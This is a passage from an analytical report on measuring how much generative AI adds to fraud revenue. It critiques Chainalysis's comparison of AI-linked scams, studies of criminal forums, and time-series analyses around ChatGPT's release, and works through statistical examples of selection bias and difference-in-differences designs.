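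These omissions are probably large. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, found that most of the AI products forum members used were mainstream ones, not tools built for crime. Forum members also resell accounts on the main chatbot services. Since January 2026, a growing number of these resellers have been cheating their customers, so a payment to one might not have bought any AI.

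### Banned accounts

AI companies can see what a fraudster asked the model to do, which tracing companies can't. When an AI company bans an account for fraud and publishes the case, it gives better evidence of use than a purchase does. But the company rarely sees whether a victim paid, and it can't see what the same person did with a rival's model or with one running on a private computer. Some requests are also ambiguous, since a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whether or not it comes from a scammer.

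Published cases can't show what share of fraud revenue came from frauds that used generative AI, because nobody knows how many fraudulent accounts went undetected. Hughes and colleagues add that AI companies and security vendors generally don't release the data behind their reports on misuse. They are also wary of case studies from the security industry, which has an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

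The companies could make these cases far more useful by searching banned accounts for payment addresses and the web addresses of fake platforms. A tracing company could then measure how much money those operations received, including those that never paid a known vendor. The sample would still over-represent careless fraudsters, since careful ones would keep such details out of their chats.

### What criminals tell one another

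Hughes and colleagues used an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, collected by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre over more than 15 years. They searched it for AI keywords and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of those threads in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the search to July 2026.

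They found much interest in AI among criminals but little disruption. Criminals were using it mainly in bulk schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as networks of fake social media accounts and websites filled with machine-written text to attract advertising money. It gave novices little help with hacking. The makers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot eventually admitted that it was ChatGPT without restrictions, and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT itself. A payment to that vendor would have marked the buyer as AI-linked, although the product added almost nothing.

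Romance fraud was one area where members did report practical use. Some generated text and video to handle more victims at once, while others used the tools to make a few conversations more convincing. One member described answering messages in a cloned voice and, when a victim insisted, appearing on a live video call with a swapped face. Others complained that victims had become warier or had turned to companion chatbots. If they are right, AI is also reducing the income of some romance scammers, including those who don't use it.

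A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), examined Dread, a discussion forum on the dark web. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine Dread communities and sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, from building technical skills to laundering the proceeds. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including ChatGPT, deepfake and WormGPT (a chatbot sold to criminals), and found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI. Only three were in the "execution" stage and five in the "extraction" stage, where criminals launder money and cash out.

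Those two stages account for only eight of the 1,102 mentions, partly because they are small. They contain 4.7% of all the posts and comments, so an even spread would have put about 52 mentions there. But a single hacking community accounts for 62% of all the mentions, which raises that estimate. At the average rate for the other eight communities, the two stages would have had about 24. Eight is a third of that number, which is still low but much less extreme than eight out of 1,102.

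The name of the execution stage is also misleading here, because the stage consists of a single community about banks, whose members discuss security checks and what triggers fraud alarms. People who spend months persuading a victim to invest would have little reason to post there. The other communities deal largely with stolen cards, forged documents and refund tricks, so the study provides little coverage of frauds that depend on persuasion. A keyword search also counts jokes about ChatGPT and misses tools that people use but don't name. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low numbers reflect a real limit, a delay in adoption, or the way operators talk in semi-public places.

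Neither study can show what happens inside scam compounds. A compound has its own managers, scripts and trainers, and it can buy software through Chinese-language Telegram groups, so its staff don't need advice from strangers on an English-language forum. Trafficked workers are also hardly free to post about how they work. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover closed groups or larger operations, and they suspect that more professional gangs commit most deepfake fraud against companies.

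They argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, forum members would by now be selling one another tools and guides for it. This is a good argument about small-time criminals who depend on such markets, but a much weaker one about scam compounds, which can keep a profitable method to themselves. Forums are therefore least informative about the frauds that take the most money. Seized computers and interviews with former compound workers would be better evidence.

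### How missed cases distort the comparison

If an analyst fails to identify some of the operations that used AI, the estimate of p will be too low. Those operations will also end up in the comparison group, where they make fraud without AI look more profitable than it is.

Suppose 100 operations would each earn $1 million a year without AI. Half use AI, which doubles their revenue to $2 million. The analyst detects a fifth of the AI users, or 10 operations.

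| Analyst's label | Operations in the group | Total revenue | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked | 10 with AI | $20 million | $2 million |
| No sign of AI | 40 with AI and 50 without | $130 million | $1.44 million |

The measured ratio is 2 divided by 1.44, or about 1.4, although the true multiplier is 2.

The two errors compound. AI added $50 million of the $150 million total, but the analyst sees AI-linked revenue of $20 million and a multiplier of 1.4, so the formula gives about $5.6 million, a ninth of the true amount.

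An analyst who knows how many AI users are hidden in the comparison group can correct the ratio. Let r be the measured ratio and h the share of operations in the comparison group that secretly use AI. If operations would otherwise earn the same on average, the true multiplier is:

m = r × (1 − h) / (1 − r × h)

Here h is 40 out of 90, or 0.44, and the formula gives a multiplier of 2. But the analyst doesn't know h. A guess of 0.3 gives a multiplier of 1.7, and a guess of 0.6 gives 3.3.

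False alarms reduce the ratio further. If the analyst also labels five of the 50 operations without AI as AI-linked, the average for the AI-linked group falls to $1.67 million and the measured ratio falls to 1.13. The analyst would then measure a 13% increase in revenue when AI had actually doubled it.

All of this assumes detection is unrelated to size. But investigators look hardest at large gangs, which also make more payments that can give them away. If the 10 detected operations would have earned $3 million each without AI and earned $6 million with it, the measured ratio would be about 4.2, even though AI only doubled every user's revenue.

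## Comparing scams that bought AI tools with those that did not

The best-known estimate of what AI adds to a scam comes from Chainalysis, which compared scams that had visible dealings with vendors of AI tools to scams that had none. Burns Koven presented the results to the Senate Committee on Aging in January 2026. The vendors are Chinese and sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, often through Telegram.

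| Measure | Scams with on-chain links to AI vendors | Scams without such links | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis also sorted scams by how much money and how many transfers they received per day. It found that 76% of the AI-linked scams were high on both, so a few very large gangs can't account for the whole gap.

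Burns Koven takes the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. Both interpretations are plausible. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. These undetected buyers tend to make the ratio too low.

The figures support the claim about reach better than the claim about persuasion. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. If those were typical payments, AI-linked scams would be earning more almost entirely because they receive more payments. But the calculation divides a median by an average, and Chainalysis put the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, according to Asia Times, which is about 20 times as much. Better persuasion could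 also increase the number of people who pay, and these figures can't separate that from scammers approaching more people.

Burns Koven also describes the AI-linked scams as more efficient. Efficiency normally means output for a given input, and the only input measured here is time. A gang with nine times as many workers would receive about nine times as many transfers a day even without AI.

### How selection could produce the whole gap

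The testimony mentions no adjustment for the size, age or type of scam, so some or all of the gap may be due to selection, since large gangs may be more likely to buy from these vendors.

In a hypothetical group of 1,100 scam operations, AI has no effect. Large operations earn $5 million each and small ones earn $500,000 each, whether or not they buy AI tools.

| Group | Large operations | Small operations | Total revenue | Average revenue |
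|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 buyers | 60 | 40 | $320 million | $3.2 million |
| 1,000 non-buyers | 49 | 951 | $720.5 million | $720,500 |

Large operations make up 60% of the buyers and 4.9% of the non-buyers. That difference alone reproduces Chainalysis's averages almost exactly. An analyst who compared buyers with non-buyers within each size group, large or small, would find no difference.

For this to happen, 55% of large operations would have to buy from visible vendors but only 4% of small ones. Price can't explain such a difference, since one vendor in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* advertised "face-changing services" for $200, which a gang earning $500,000 could easily afford. Language and contacts explain it better. The vendors advertise in the same Chinese-language groups where scam compounds buy stolen data and laundering services, while someone working alone in another country is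 more likely to use an ordinary chatbot. Investigators are also more likely to detect a large gang's purchases.

The truth probably lies somewhere between no selection and nothing but selection. Let s be the number of times more that buyers would have earned than non-buyers if neither had AI. The measured ratio is then m × s, and Chainalysis's 4.45 (before rounding) is consistent with any of these combinations:

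| Buyers' advantage without AI (s) | Revenue multiplier (m) | Revenue added by AI per AI-linked operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 2.2 | $1.8 million |
| 3.5 | 1.3 | $0.7 million |
| 4.45 | 1 | None |

The comparison doesn't show which row is right, and it doesn't set a ceiling on m. If struggling gangs were the most eager to buy, s would be below 1 and the true multiplier would be above 4.45. That seems less likely than large gangs buying more, but only data on the buyers' earnings before they bought could settle it.

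A few enormous scams can also distort an average. Smart Business Corp, a Ponzi scheme aimed at Spanish speakers, had received $1.5 billion on public blockchains by early 2025, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Adding one scheme of that size to a comparison group of 1,000 would raise the group's average by about $1.5 million and erase most of the gap. The testimony doesn't give the number of operations in either group.

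### Phishing kits, social media accounts and pencils

Burns Koven's testimony contains two other figures that help test this kind of comparison. Scams that use phishing kits (ready-made sets of fake websites and messages) are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Their average transactions are only four and two times larger, respectively. If "effective" refers to revenue, most of the gap comes from the number of transactions, which would be about 172 times higher for kit users and 119 times higher for account buyers.

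Phishing kits are unlikely to cause all of the 688-fold difference in earnings. If they did, a gang earning $1 million with a kit would have earned about $1,450 without one. Some of these kits cost $50, and a gang that lost its kit could buy another or pay a programmer to build one. Much of the difference must come from comparing industrial operations with small ones. If scale can matter that much for phishing kits, it could easily account for the ratio of 4.5 for AI tools.

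We can't use the 688 to work out how much of the 4.5 is due to selection, because phishing kits may well have large effects. A scam that sends fake toll notices by text needs a website where victims can enter their card details. Criminals used the Lighthouse kit to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days, which nobody could have done by hand. Some buyers would have run no phishing scam at all without a kit, so they owe all their phishing revenue to it. Still, the 688 is evidence that the method can produce huge ratios which nobody should read as the effect of a tool.

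Some of the money counted may not have come from victims. Asia Times describes a group called Taihe Gong that bought Lighthouse kits, is suspected of selling phishing kits itself, and received payments from money-laundering networks. If Chainalysis counted such payments as scam revenue, part of the 688 figure reflects trade between criminals.

A better test would use a purchase that could not plausibly raise revenue. Labour economists have used a similar test to study computers and wages. People who used a computer at work earned more than people who didn't, but employers might have given computers to workers who were already better paid. DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, applied the same method to other tools in three large German surveys. They found large wage gaps for people who used calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and even for people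 who sat down to work. Since using a pencil was unlikely to raise anyone's pay, the wage gap for computers was weak evidence that using a computer did.

Spitz-Oener's *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* used a more recent wave of the same German data and found that the pencil effect had disappeared, which reopened the question about computers. A comparison that fails a test like this gives an unreliable result, but the effect it was meant to measure may still exist.

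### Following an operation before and after it buys

The simplest way to remove differences between gangs is to compare each gang with itself. Chainalysis must already hold much of the necessary data, because it needs dated deposits and dated vendor payments to produce its present figures. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Select operations with at least six months of recorded deposits before their first known payment to an AI vendor.
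2. Divide each operation's revenue in the six months after that payment by its revenue in the six months before.
3. Calculate the same ratio, over the same calendar months, for operations that bought nothing from AI vendors.
4. Divide the buyers' ratio by the non-buyers' ratio.

Suppose buyers' revenue rises from $100,000 a month to $180,000, a ratio of 1.8. Over the same months, non-buyers' revenue rises by 50%, a ratio of 1.5, perhaps because a boom in cryptocurrency prices makes fake investments easier to sell. The estimated multiplier is 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2.

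The greatest danger in this comparison is that gangs buy software when they are about to expand. For example, a manager might rent another floor, increase the staff from 20 to 40 and buy face-swapping software for the new workers, all in the same week. If revenue doubles over the next few months, an analyst could credit the software with an increase that came from the extra workers.

Plotting monthly revenue before the purchase can reveal an expansion that had already begun, because revenue would already have been rising, but not one that began on the day of the purchase. Payments for stolen data, social media accounts or recruitment in the same weeks as the purchase suggest that a gang was expanding. An analyst could repeat the calculation without the gangs that made such payments, but some of the remaining gangs would have paid for their expansion in cash.

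Gangs may also buy AI tools after a few bad months. If revenue would have recovered anyway, the recovery will look like an effect of AI.

The delay between buying a tool and a rise in revenue can also help show whether the tool caused the rise. Romance baiting usually takes weeks or months to produce a payment, so new victims recruited with a chatbot can't explain a rise in the first few days. A face-swapping tool might raise revenue sooner by convincing victims who were already hesitating. In an impersonation scam that takes an hour, any effect should appear almost at once.

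Even good data on purchases may give the wrong date for when a gang started using AI. A gang might have used a free chatbot for a year before it paid a known vendor, and the calculation would then measure only what the paid tool added to the free one. If the gang moves to new receiving addresses when it buys the software, its revenue will seem to collapse unless the analyst finds the new addresses. The method also leaves out new gangs, because they have no earlier revenue for comparison.

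### Matching buyers with similar non-buyers

The before-and-after calculation still needs a suitable comparison group, because large gangs may grow at a different rate from small ones. The analyst forms this group by matching each buyer with non-buyers that, on the date of the purchase, were running the same type of scam, had been receiving money for about as long, and had earned about the same over the previous three months.

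Suppose a scam earned $300,000 in the three months before it bought AI tools and $720,000 in the six months after. The average non-buyer earned $150,000 in those six months, so the buyer earned 4.8 times as much. But non-buyers that had also earned $300,000 beforehand went on to earn $600,000, so the buyer earned only 1.2 times as much as they did.

Age matters because an older operation has had more time both to accumulate revenue and to make a traceable purchase. The two groups may differ in age. In Chainalysis's figures, AI-linked scams earned 9.3 times as much per day but only 4.5 times as much in total, which is consistent with having run for about half as long. Comparing medians with averages could also produce this discrepancy.

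The analyst has to match scams that bought AI tools with those that did not using only data from before the purchase. Matching on lifetime revenue would pair a gang that grew large because of AI with one that grew large without it, and the results would no longer show AI's effect.

Matching requires deposit histories for many non-buyers, including large ones, and there may not be enough of them. The invented example had 60 large buyers but only 49 large non-buyers, and among the largest real gangs there may be none that an analyst could confidently call a non-buyer. Some apparent non-buyers will be using AI without the analyst knowing, which would pull the estimate towards 1.

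Matching scams on only three months of revenue causes a different error. A small scam that did not buy AI tools but had one unusually good quarter can look like a good match for a buyer that earns that much every quarter. When the small scam's revenue falls back to its usual level, the buyer appears to have gained from the tools even if they had no effect. Matching on a year of revenue reduces this error but excludes scams less than a year old.

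Two gangs with identical revenue can also differ in ways that a blockchain doesn't record, such as how well they are managed, how well their staff speak English or whether the local police protect them. If the better-managed gang is also quicker to buy new software, matching will attribute some of its later success to AI.

### Other purchases and larger doses

An analyst can check for these hidden differences by running the same calculation on purchases unrelated to AI. Suppose that, relative to matched non-buyers, a gang's revenue rises by 50% after its first payment to an AI vendor and by 40% after its first payment for web hosting. Growing gangs evidently see most of that increase whatever they buy. Dividing 1.5 by 1.4 leaves a multiplier of about 1.07 for AI.

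This comparison needs reliable labels for several kinds of vendor and enough gangs that bought one service without the other. The second requirement may be hard to meet, because a gang that bought face-swapping software may well have bought accounts and lists of targets in the same month. In 2024 Chainalysis counted 2,345 transfers among scams and vendors on the Huione marketplace that sold AI services, data, infrastructure or social media management. The scams paid mainly for social media management.

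Web hosting isn't neutral either, because a fake trading platform needs it. Treating the 40% as pure selection therefore removes a real effect and makes the estimate for AI too low. The closest thing to a neutral purchase might be a compound's payments for staff meals, but tracing companies have little reason to identify caterers.

An analyst can also check whether revenue rises more among gangs that buy more AI. This would require the amount each gang spent, some idea of what it bought, and a measure of its size before the purchase. If revenue rose by 5% among gangs that bought one licence per ten workers and by 20% among those that bought one for every worker, that would be better evidence of an effect than a difference between buyers and non-buyers.

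Using the total number of licences would reintroduce selection bias, because a gang with 200 workers needs more licences than a gang with 10. Dividing by the number of workers helps, but payment records rarely show how many workers a gang has, and dividing by earlier revenue is a cruder substitute. Planned expansion can look like an effect of AI, since a gang that intends to triple its staff will buy more licences than one that intends to add a few people. Spending can also be a poor measure of use, since a whole compound might share one copy of a program.

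Planned expansion would matter much less if somebody other than the gang decided when it gained or lost its tools, as could happen if police raided a vendor. The analyst would compare that vendor's customers with customers of other vendors before and after the raid. If the raided vendor's customers could switch to another vendor, the result would measure only what this vendor added, not what AI as a whole added.

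The disruption of Huione's marketplace was a less useful case. According to Burns Koven, Telegram removed some of the marketplace's accounts, but the vendors kept advertising elsewhere and their business was largely uninterrupted. The disruption also affected money launderers, so even a fall in scam revenue would have had more than one possible cause.

### The claim that scam revenue follows AI purchases

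In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis had already compared the timing of payments to AI software vendors on Huione with that of deposits to five major romance-baiting scams that had dealings with the marketplace. When the vendors' receipts rose, the scams' receipts rose 2 to 11 days later. The vendors' receipts rose again 20 to 27 days after that. Chainalysis concluded that scammers were probably reinvesting their proceeds in AI technology to carry out new scams.

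The report also describes one buyer that paid an AI vendor on October 22, received its first scam proceeds on October 25 and received more on October 31. Chainalysis takes this as a sign of how quickly scammers put the tools to use.

The order of events fits that explanation, but the delay is suspiciously short. According to the same report, romance baiting can take months or even years to produce payments, so a victim who paid on October 25 had probably been talking to the scammers since well before October 22. The software might have helped persuade the victim to pay, or the gang might have set up a new address and bought new software for an operation that was already under way. The buyer had no earlier scam proceeds to compare with the later ones.

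The pattern in the five scams could also come from a monthly cycle, since the two delays add up to roughly a month (22 to 38 days). Vendors may charge by the month, gangs may pay their bills on a fixed date, and victims may have more money to send after payday. Any two series that rise and fall monthly will stay a steady number of days apart, even if neither affects the other. Saying that the vendors' receipts come first is also arbitrary in a repeating cycle, because the scams' receipts come before the next payments to vendors.

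Five scams are too few to rule this out, particularly since Chainalysis chose scams that were already connected to Huione. The vendors' receipts also include payments from their other customers. A stronger analysis would use each scam's own purchases, choose the delay to test before looking at the data, and check whether deposits also rise after payments to Huione's sellers of data or hosting.

Repeat purchases suggest that gangs find the software worth its price, but even a small benefit would justify the purchase. A $200 tool would pay for itself by raising the revenue of a $3.2 million operation by less than 0.01%, or by saving a few days' wages.

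### How a revenue ratio became a finding about profit

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) calls AI-enabled fraud schemes an estimated "4.5 times more profitable" than other fraud. The footnote for this version of the 4.5 figure cites only Chainalysis's blog post of 13 January 2026. Much of the assessment draws on police data from member countries, so a reader who missed the footnote could easily assume that this number did too.

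INTERPOL applied Chainalysis's ratio to AI-enabled financial fraud in general, but Chainalysis had compared only cryptocurrency scams with and without visible links to certain vendors. INTERPOL also described the ratio as one of profit, whereas Chainalysis had measured revenue. Suppose the average AI-linked operation spends $2.4 million of its $3.2 million revenue on staff, data and laundering, and the average operation without a link spends $319,000 of its $719,000. Their profits are $800,000 and $400,000, a ratio of 2. With different costs the ratio could be above 4.5, but Chainalysis did not publish the costs needed to calculate it.

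Some press coverage had already changed revenue to profit by then. In January PYMNTS reported that AI-enabled scams were 4.5 times more profitable, and attributed this to Chainalysis. Tom's Hardware, in *Report estimates USD17 billion worth of bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone*, called AI-powered scams "significantly more effective", though it also gave the two averages and mentioned the on-chain links. DIGIT stayed closer to the original by writing about revenue and about scams with and without "visible links to AI".

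In its press release of 16 March, INTERPOL (2026) listed the 4.5 figure as a key finding without naming a source. The next sentence described "agentic" AI, which can plan and carry out a fraud campaign by itself. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) then attributed the higher profits to agentic AI, although Chainalysis had looked at buyers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Rozana Spokesman's *Global Fraud Losses Hit USD 442 Billion* reported that AI-driven fraud was 4.5 times more dangerous.

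The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reported Chainalysis's numbers accurately but described them as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them," when Chainalysis had compared different operations. Nobody has yet published what the same operations earned before and after they bought AI tools.

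## Comparing fraud before and after AI tools became available

An analyst who can't see which gangs use AI can still compare total fraud before and after the tools appeared. The usual method is interrupted time series analysis, which extends the earlier trend past some event and treats the extension as the counterfactual. It fits this regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Time + β₂ × After + β₃ × TimeSince + ε

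Y is the number of frauds, reports or dollars in a given week. Time counts the weeks since the series began, After is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and TimeSince counts the weeks since the event. The coefficient β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the weekly trend before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend afterwards. The error term ε is the variation that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

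The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line without the event. If anything else changed at about the same time, its effect ends up in β₂ or β₃.

### A jump in reports when ChatGPT came out

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applied this method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using two public databases. Chainabuse, TRM Labs' reporting site, supplied 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from January 2021 to October 2023. AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet (IP) addresses used for malicious activity, supplied 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023.

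| Coefficient | Scam reports per week | Malicious IP addresses per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 528.9 | 3,931,000 |
| Earlier trend (β₁) | +4.2 | +14,110 |
| Jump at ChatGPT's release (β₂) | +721.7 | +1,120,000 |
| Change in trend afterwards (β₃) | +10.2 | −16,670 |

Both jumps are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce estimates this large if nothing had changed. The steeper trend in scam reports is barely significant (p = 0.044), and the change in the IP trend is not significant.

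Luu and Samuel then ran a second model that accounts for each week's count resembling the previous week's and, for scam reports, also controls for the price of Bitcoin. The jump in scam reports barely changed, to 700, but its 95% confidence interval widened to between 58 and 1,342. The later rise was no longer significant, while the jump in IP addresses remained significant.

AbuseIPDB is of little use for measuring fraud. Its reports range from web scraping to attacks that knock a site offline, and the count rises whenever more administrators connect their servers to it. The scam series is more relevant, although it counts reports rather than money. Luu and Samuel warn against reading either result as proof of causation. They also say that a control series, which the event should not have affected, would strengthen the method, but they didn't include one.

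### Too large and too early

By the end of November 2022, the earlier trend had run for about 100 weeks and predicts roughly 950 scam reports a week. A jump of 722 reports a week is 76% of that level. By October 2023, in the model, the break accounts for about 1,180 reports a week, more than the 1,140 predicted without it. If AI were the cause, it would have more than doubled scam reports in ten months, with most of the increase coming immediately.

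People don't take up new software that quickly. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2025) measured AI-written text in complaints to an American financial regulator. Its use began to rise sharply three to four months after ChatGPT's release. The share of text flagged as AI-written rose from 1.5%, the method's false-alarm rate, to 15.3% in August 2023. Fraudsters may be quicker than ordinary consumers, but even if 15% of scams had used ChatGPT in its first week, those scams would have had to generate about six times as many reports as before to raise the total by 76%.

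Evidence from email also points to slow adoption. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study by the security company with researchers at Columbia and Chicago. They calibrated their detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. The AI-written share then rose steadily, reaching 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks by April 2025, nearly two and a half years after the release that supposedly marks the break.

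The security firm Darktrace saw little change in the number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users, according to Fortune (2023), although the attackers' tactics did shift. Fraud reports are also likely to lag behind adoption of AI tools. A romance-baiting victim whom a scammer first contacted on 30 November would probably not have paid by Christmas, and would have reported the fraud later still.

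The bankruptcy of FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, fits the timing better. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Customers who had lost their savings had reason to look for somewhere to report the loss, and the news coverage probably made other people check whether their own platforms were genuine. A regression with a single break can't separate two events so close together, but an analyst could at least refit the model with the break in each week of 2022 in turn and see which date fits best. If a week in early November or in summer fits better than the last week of November, ChatGPT is unlikely to be the cause.

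### Reports from before the website existed

The history of Chainabuse may explain much of the jump. The site opened on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports" available to search, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022). Luu and Samuel's series begins more than 16 months earlier, and their fitted line implies tens of thousands of reports before the site opened. They don't explain where those reports came from. Somebody may have imported them from another database, or victims may have filed them later with earlier dates.

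Growing use of a fraud-reporting website can produce a false jump in reports. Suppose reports stay at 500 a week for 72 weeks, until a new reporting site opens. They then rise by 25 a week as more people hear of the site, reaching 1,200 in week 100. Nothing happens that week, and reports keep rising at the same rate. A straight line fitted to the first 100 weeks gives about 840 for week 100, because it averages the flat and steep parts. An analyst who puts the break at week 100 would therefore find a jump of about 360 reports, or 43%.

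Chainabuse also absorbed an older rival, BitcoinAbuse, which is the subject of *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024). BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023, within Luu and Samuel's "after" period, so the redirection could account for part of the steeper trend. The paper's yearly counts imply that BitcoinAbuse received about 1,290 reports a week in 2022 and only about 620 a week in early 2023, before the redirection. Its reports therefore roughly halved in the same months that Chainabuse's appeared to jump, which may simply mean that people were changing where they reported.

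The total number of reports kept growing as the site expanded. On 11 October 2023, the day after Luu and Samuel's data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and merged the old reports into Chainabuse. It also announced 17 new partners, including popular wallets whose users could now report scams, and put the total at nearly 500,000 reports. BitcoinAbuse had collected about 335,000 by June, so most of Chainabuse's reports may have come from there. By November 2024 the total had passed 700,000, according to TRM Labs (2024).

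Luu and Samuel's figures are also inconsistent. A regression of this kind reproduces the total of the series it was fitted to, but their coefficients imply about 164,000 reports rather than the actual 281,115. They don't explain the difference of about 117,000.

Many reports on such sites are unrelated to fraud. BitcoinAbuse did not check submissions, and of the 43,693 reports that Gomez and colleagues could classify, 22,777 described no abuse. Most of those were spam meant to advertise services or pollute the database. Because the researchers mainly labelled large groups of near-identical texts, spam probably makes up a smaller share of the whole database than of this sample. But one spammer with a script could change a weekly count by hundreds of reports.

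Chainabuse is more useful for learning how scams work, because a surge in new users distorts those findings less. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) uses 2,570 victims' accounts from Chainabuse and a second site to examine how scammers make contact, build trust and take the money. TRM Labs itself left unverified public reports out of its figures for cryptocurrency crime in 2023.

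The amounts of money lost to scams don't show a clear break after generative AI tools became available. Cryptocurrency-related losses reported to the FBI rose 45% in 2023, to $5.6 billion. For the same year, Chainalysis first estimated that scam revenue worldwide had fallen 29.2%, although revenue from romance scams more than doubled, according to The Daily Hodl (2024). Burns Koven later told the Senate that, by the company's updated count, scammers had received over $12 billion in each of the past five years, including 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

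### Other changes in the same years

Even a perfect record of fraud revenue would leave several rival explanations for any rise or fall after 2022.

A boom in cryptocurrency prices or adoption can raise fraud even without AI. Luu and Samuel controlled for the Bitcoin price in the same week, but people may take months to respond to a boom. Bitcoin is also a poor proxy for the currencies that criminals use. TRM Labs found that Bitcoin carried only 18% of illicit volume in 2023, compared with 45% for the Tron blockchain (Fortune, 2024). The number of new customers at exchanges, lagged by a few months, would be a better control.

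Scam compounds were expanding as generative AI tools became available, so a before-and-after comparison can't cleanly separate their effect on fraud from AI's. Burns Koven says that Huione began to play a central role in laundering money for the compounds around 2022. A compound that opened that summer would have started producing payments and complaints at about the time ChatGPT appeared. When police close a compound, its payments and complaints fall, at least until its managers reopen elsewhere.

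Enforcement can hide an increase in fraud caused by AI. In 2025 the American and British governments imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, and the US Treasury's financial-crime unit cut Huione off from the American financial system. If such measures reduce fraud by 10% while AI adds 10%, the total barely changes. Enforcement can also raise measured revenue, because seized computers reveal addresses, and tracing companies then add the money those addresses received to their totals.

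Stablecoins made it easier for fraudsters to take large payments without the risk that the money would lose value before they cashed out. An analyst can check for this effect by comparing cryptocurrency fraud with bank-transfer fraud of the same type, since AI should help with both, but stablecoins should help mainly with cryptocurrency fraud.

A data breach gives scam callers who buy the stolen list the names, phone numbers and perhaps the banks of potential victims. The breach should raise fraud mostly among people on the list, so a bank that knows which of its customers are on it can compare them with its other customers.

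Platform policy and bank defences usually change at one company on a known date. If a social network starts checking who pays for investment adverts, scams that begin there should fall relative to scams that begin elsewhere. If one bank starts delaying large first-time transfers, an analyst can estimate AI's effect from banks that didn't change their defences, though some of the fraud may have moved to those banks.

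AI could increase fraud without being used to commit it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that generative AI may affect cybercrime most by putting legitimate software developers out of work and pushing some of them into fraud. A before-and-after comparison would count the money these people steal as an effect of AI, even if they never used a chatbot. An AI developer choosing safeguards would want to exclude that money, because blocking fraudulent requests would not stop people who commit fraud without AI.

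### Comparing frauds that AI helps more and less

Most of these rival causes affect many kinds of fraud at once, so difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in a group that AI should affect strongly with the change in a group it should affect weakly.

Language offers one such contrast. Before chatbots, gangs could easily find people who wrote good English but not many who wrote good Finnish or Hungarian. Suppose losses to persuasion scams develop as follows:

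| Victims' language | Year before AI (€ million) | Year with AI (€ million) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Hungarian | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| English | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |

Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so AI appears to have raised losses among Finnish and Hungarian speakers by 25%.

The estimated effect of AI can depend on whether the analyst compares changes in euros or as ratios. Losses grew by 20 million euros in the small languages and 40 million in English, so subtracting the English increase from the small-language increase would suggest that AI reduced fraud by 20 million euros. Ratios make more sense for groups of such different sizes, since a boom or a new payment system is more likely to raise losses in both by a similar percentage than by the same number of euros. The analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results.

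The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that losses in both groups would have grown by the same percentage without AI. Nobody can observe that, but earlier years provide a test. If losses had grown from 36 to 40 in the small languages and from 180 to 200 in English during the previous year, both would have grown by 11%, and the assumption would look reasonable. If losses in the small languages had instead grown from 32 to 40, they would already have been growing faster than English losses, by a factor of 1.125. If that trend had continued without AI, the estimate of AI's effect would fall from 25% to about 11% (1.25 / 1.125).

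A second test uses a fraud for which language hardly matters, such as online spending with stolen card numbers. If that fraud also grew faster in Finland and Hungary, something other than fluent chatbots probably contributed to the increase there. A gap caused by chatbots should also open gradually, as the models improve in each language, rather than in the week of a product launch.

Even if the trends are parallel, 1.25 is only the ratio of AI's effects on the two groups. If AI also raised fraud against English speakers by 10%, it raised fraud in the small languages by 37.5% (1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375). The estimate can also count fraud that moved between the groups as new fraud. Suppose fraud in both groups would have grown by 25% without AI, to €50 million and €250 million, but gangs used AI translation to shift €10 million of their takings from English speakers to speakers of the small languages.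 This would produce exactly the figures in the table, although total fraud would be €300 million with or without AI.

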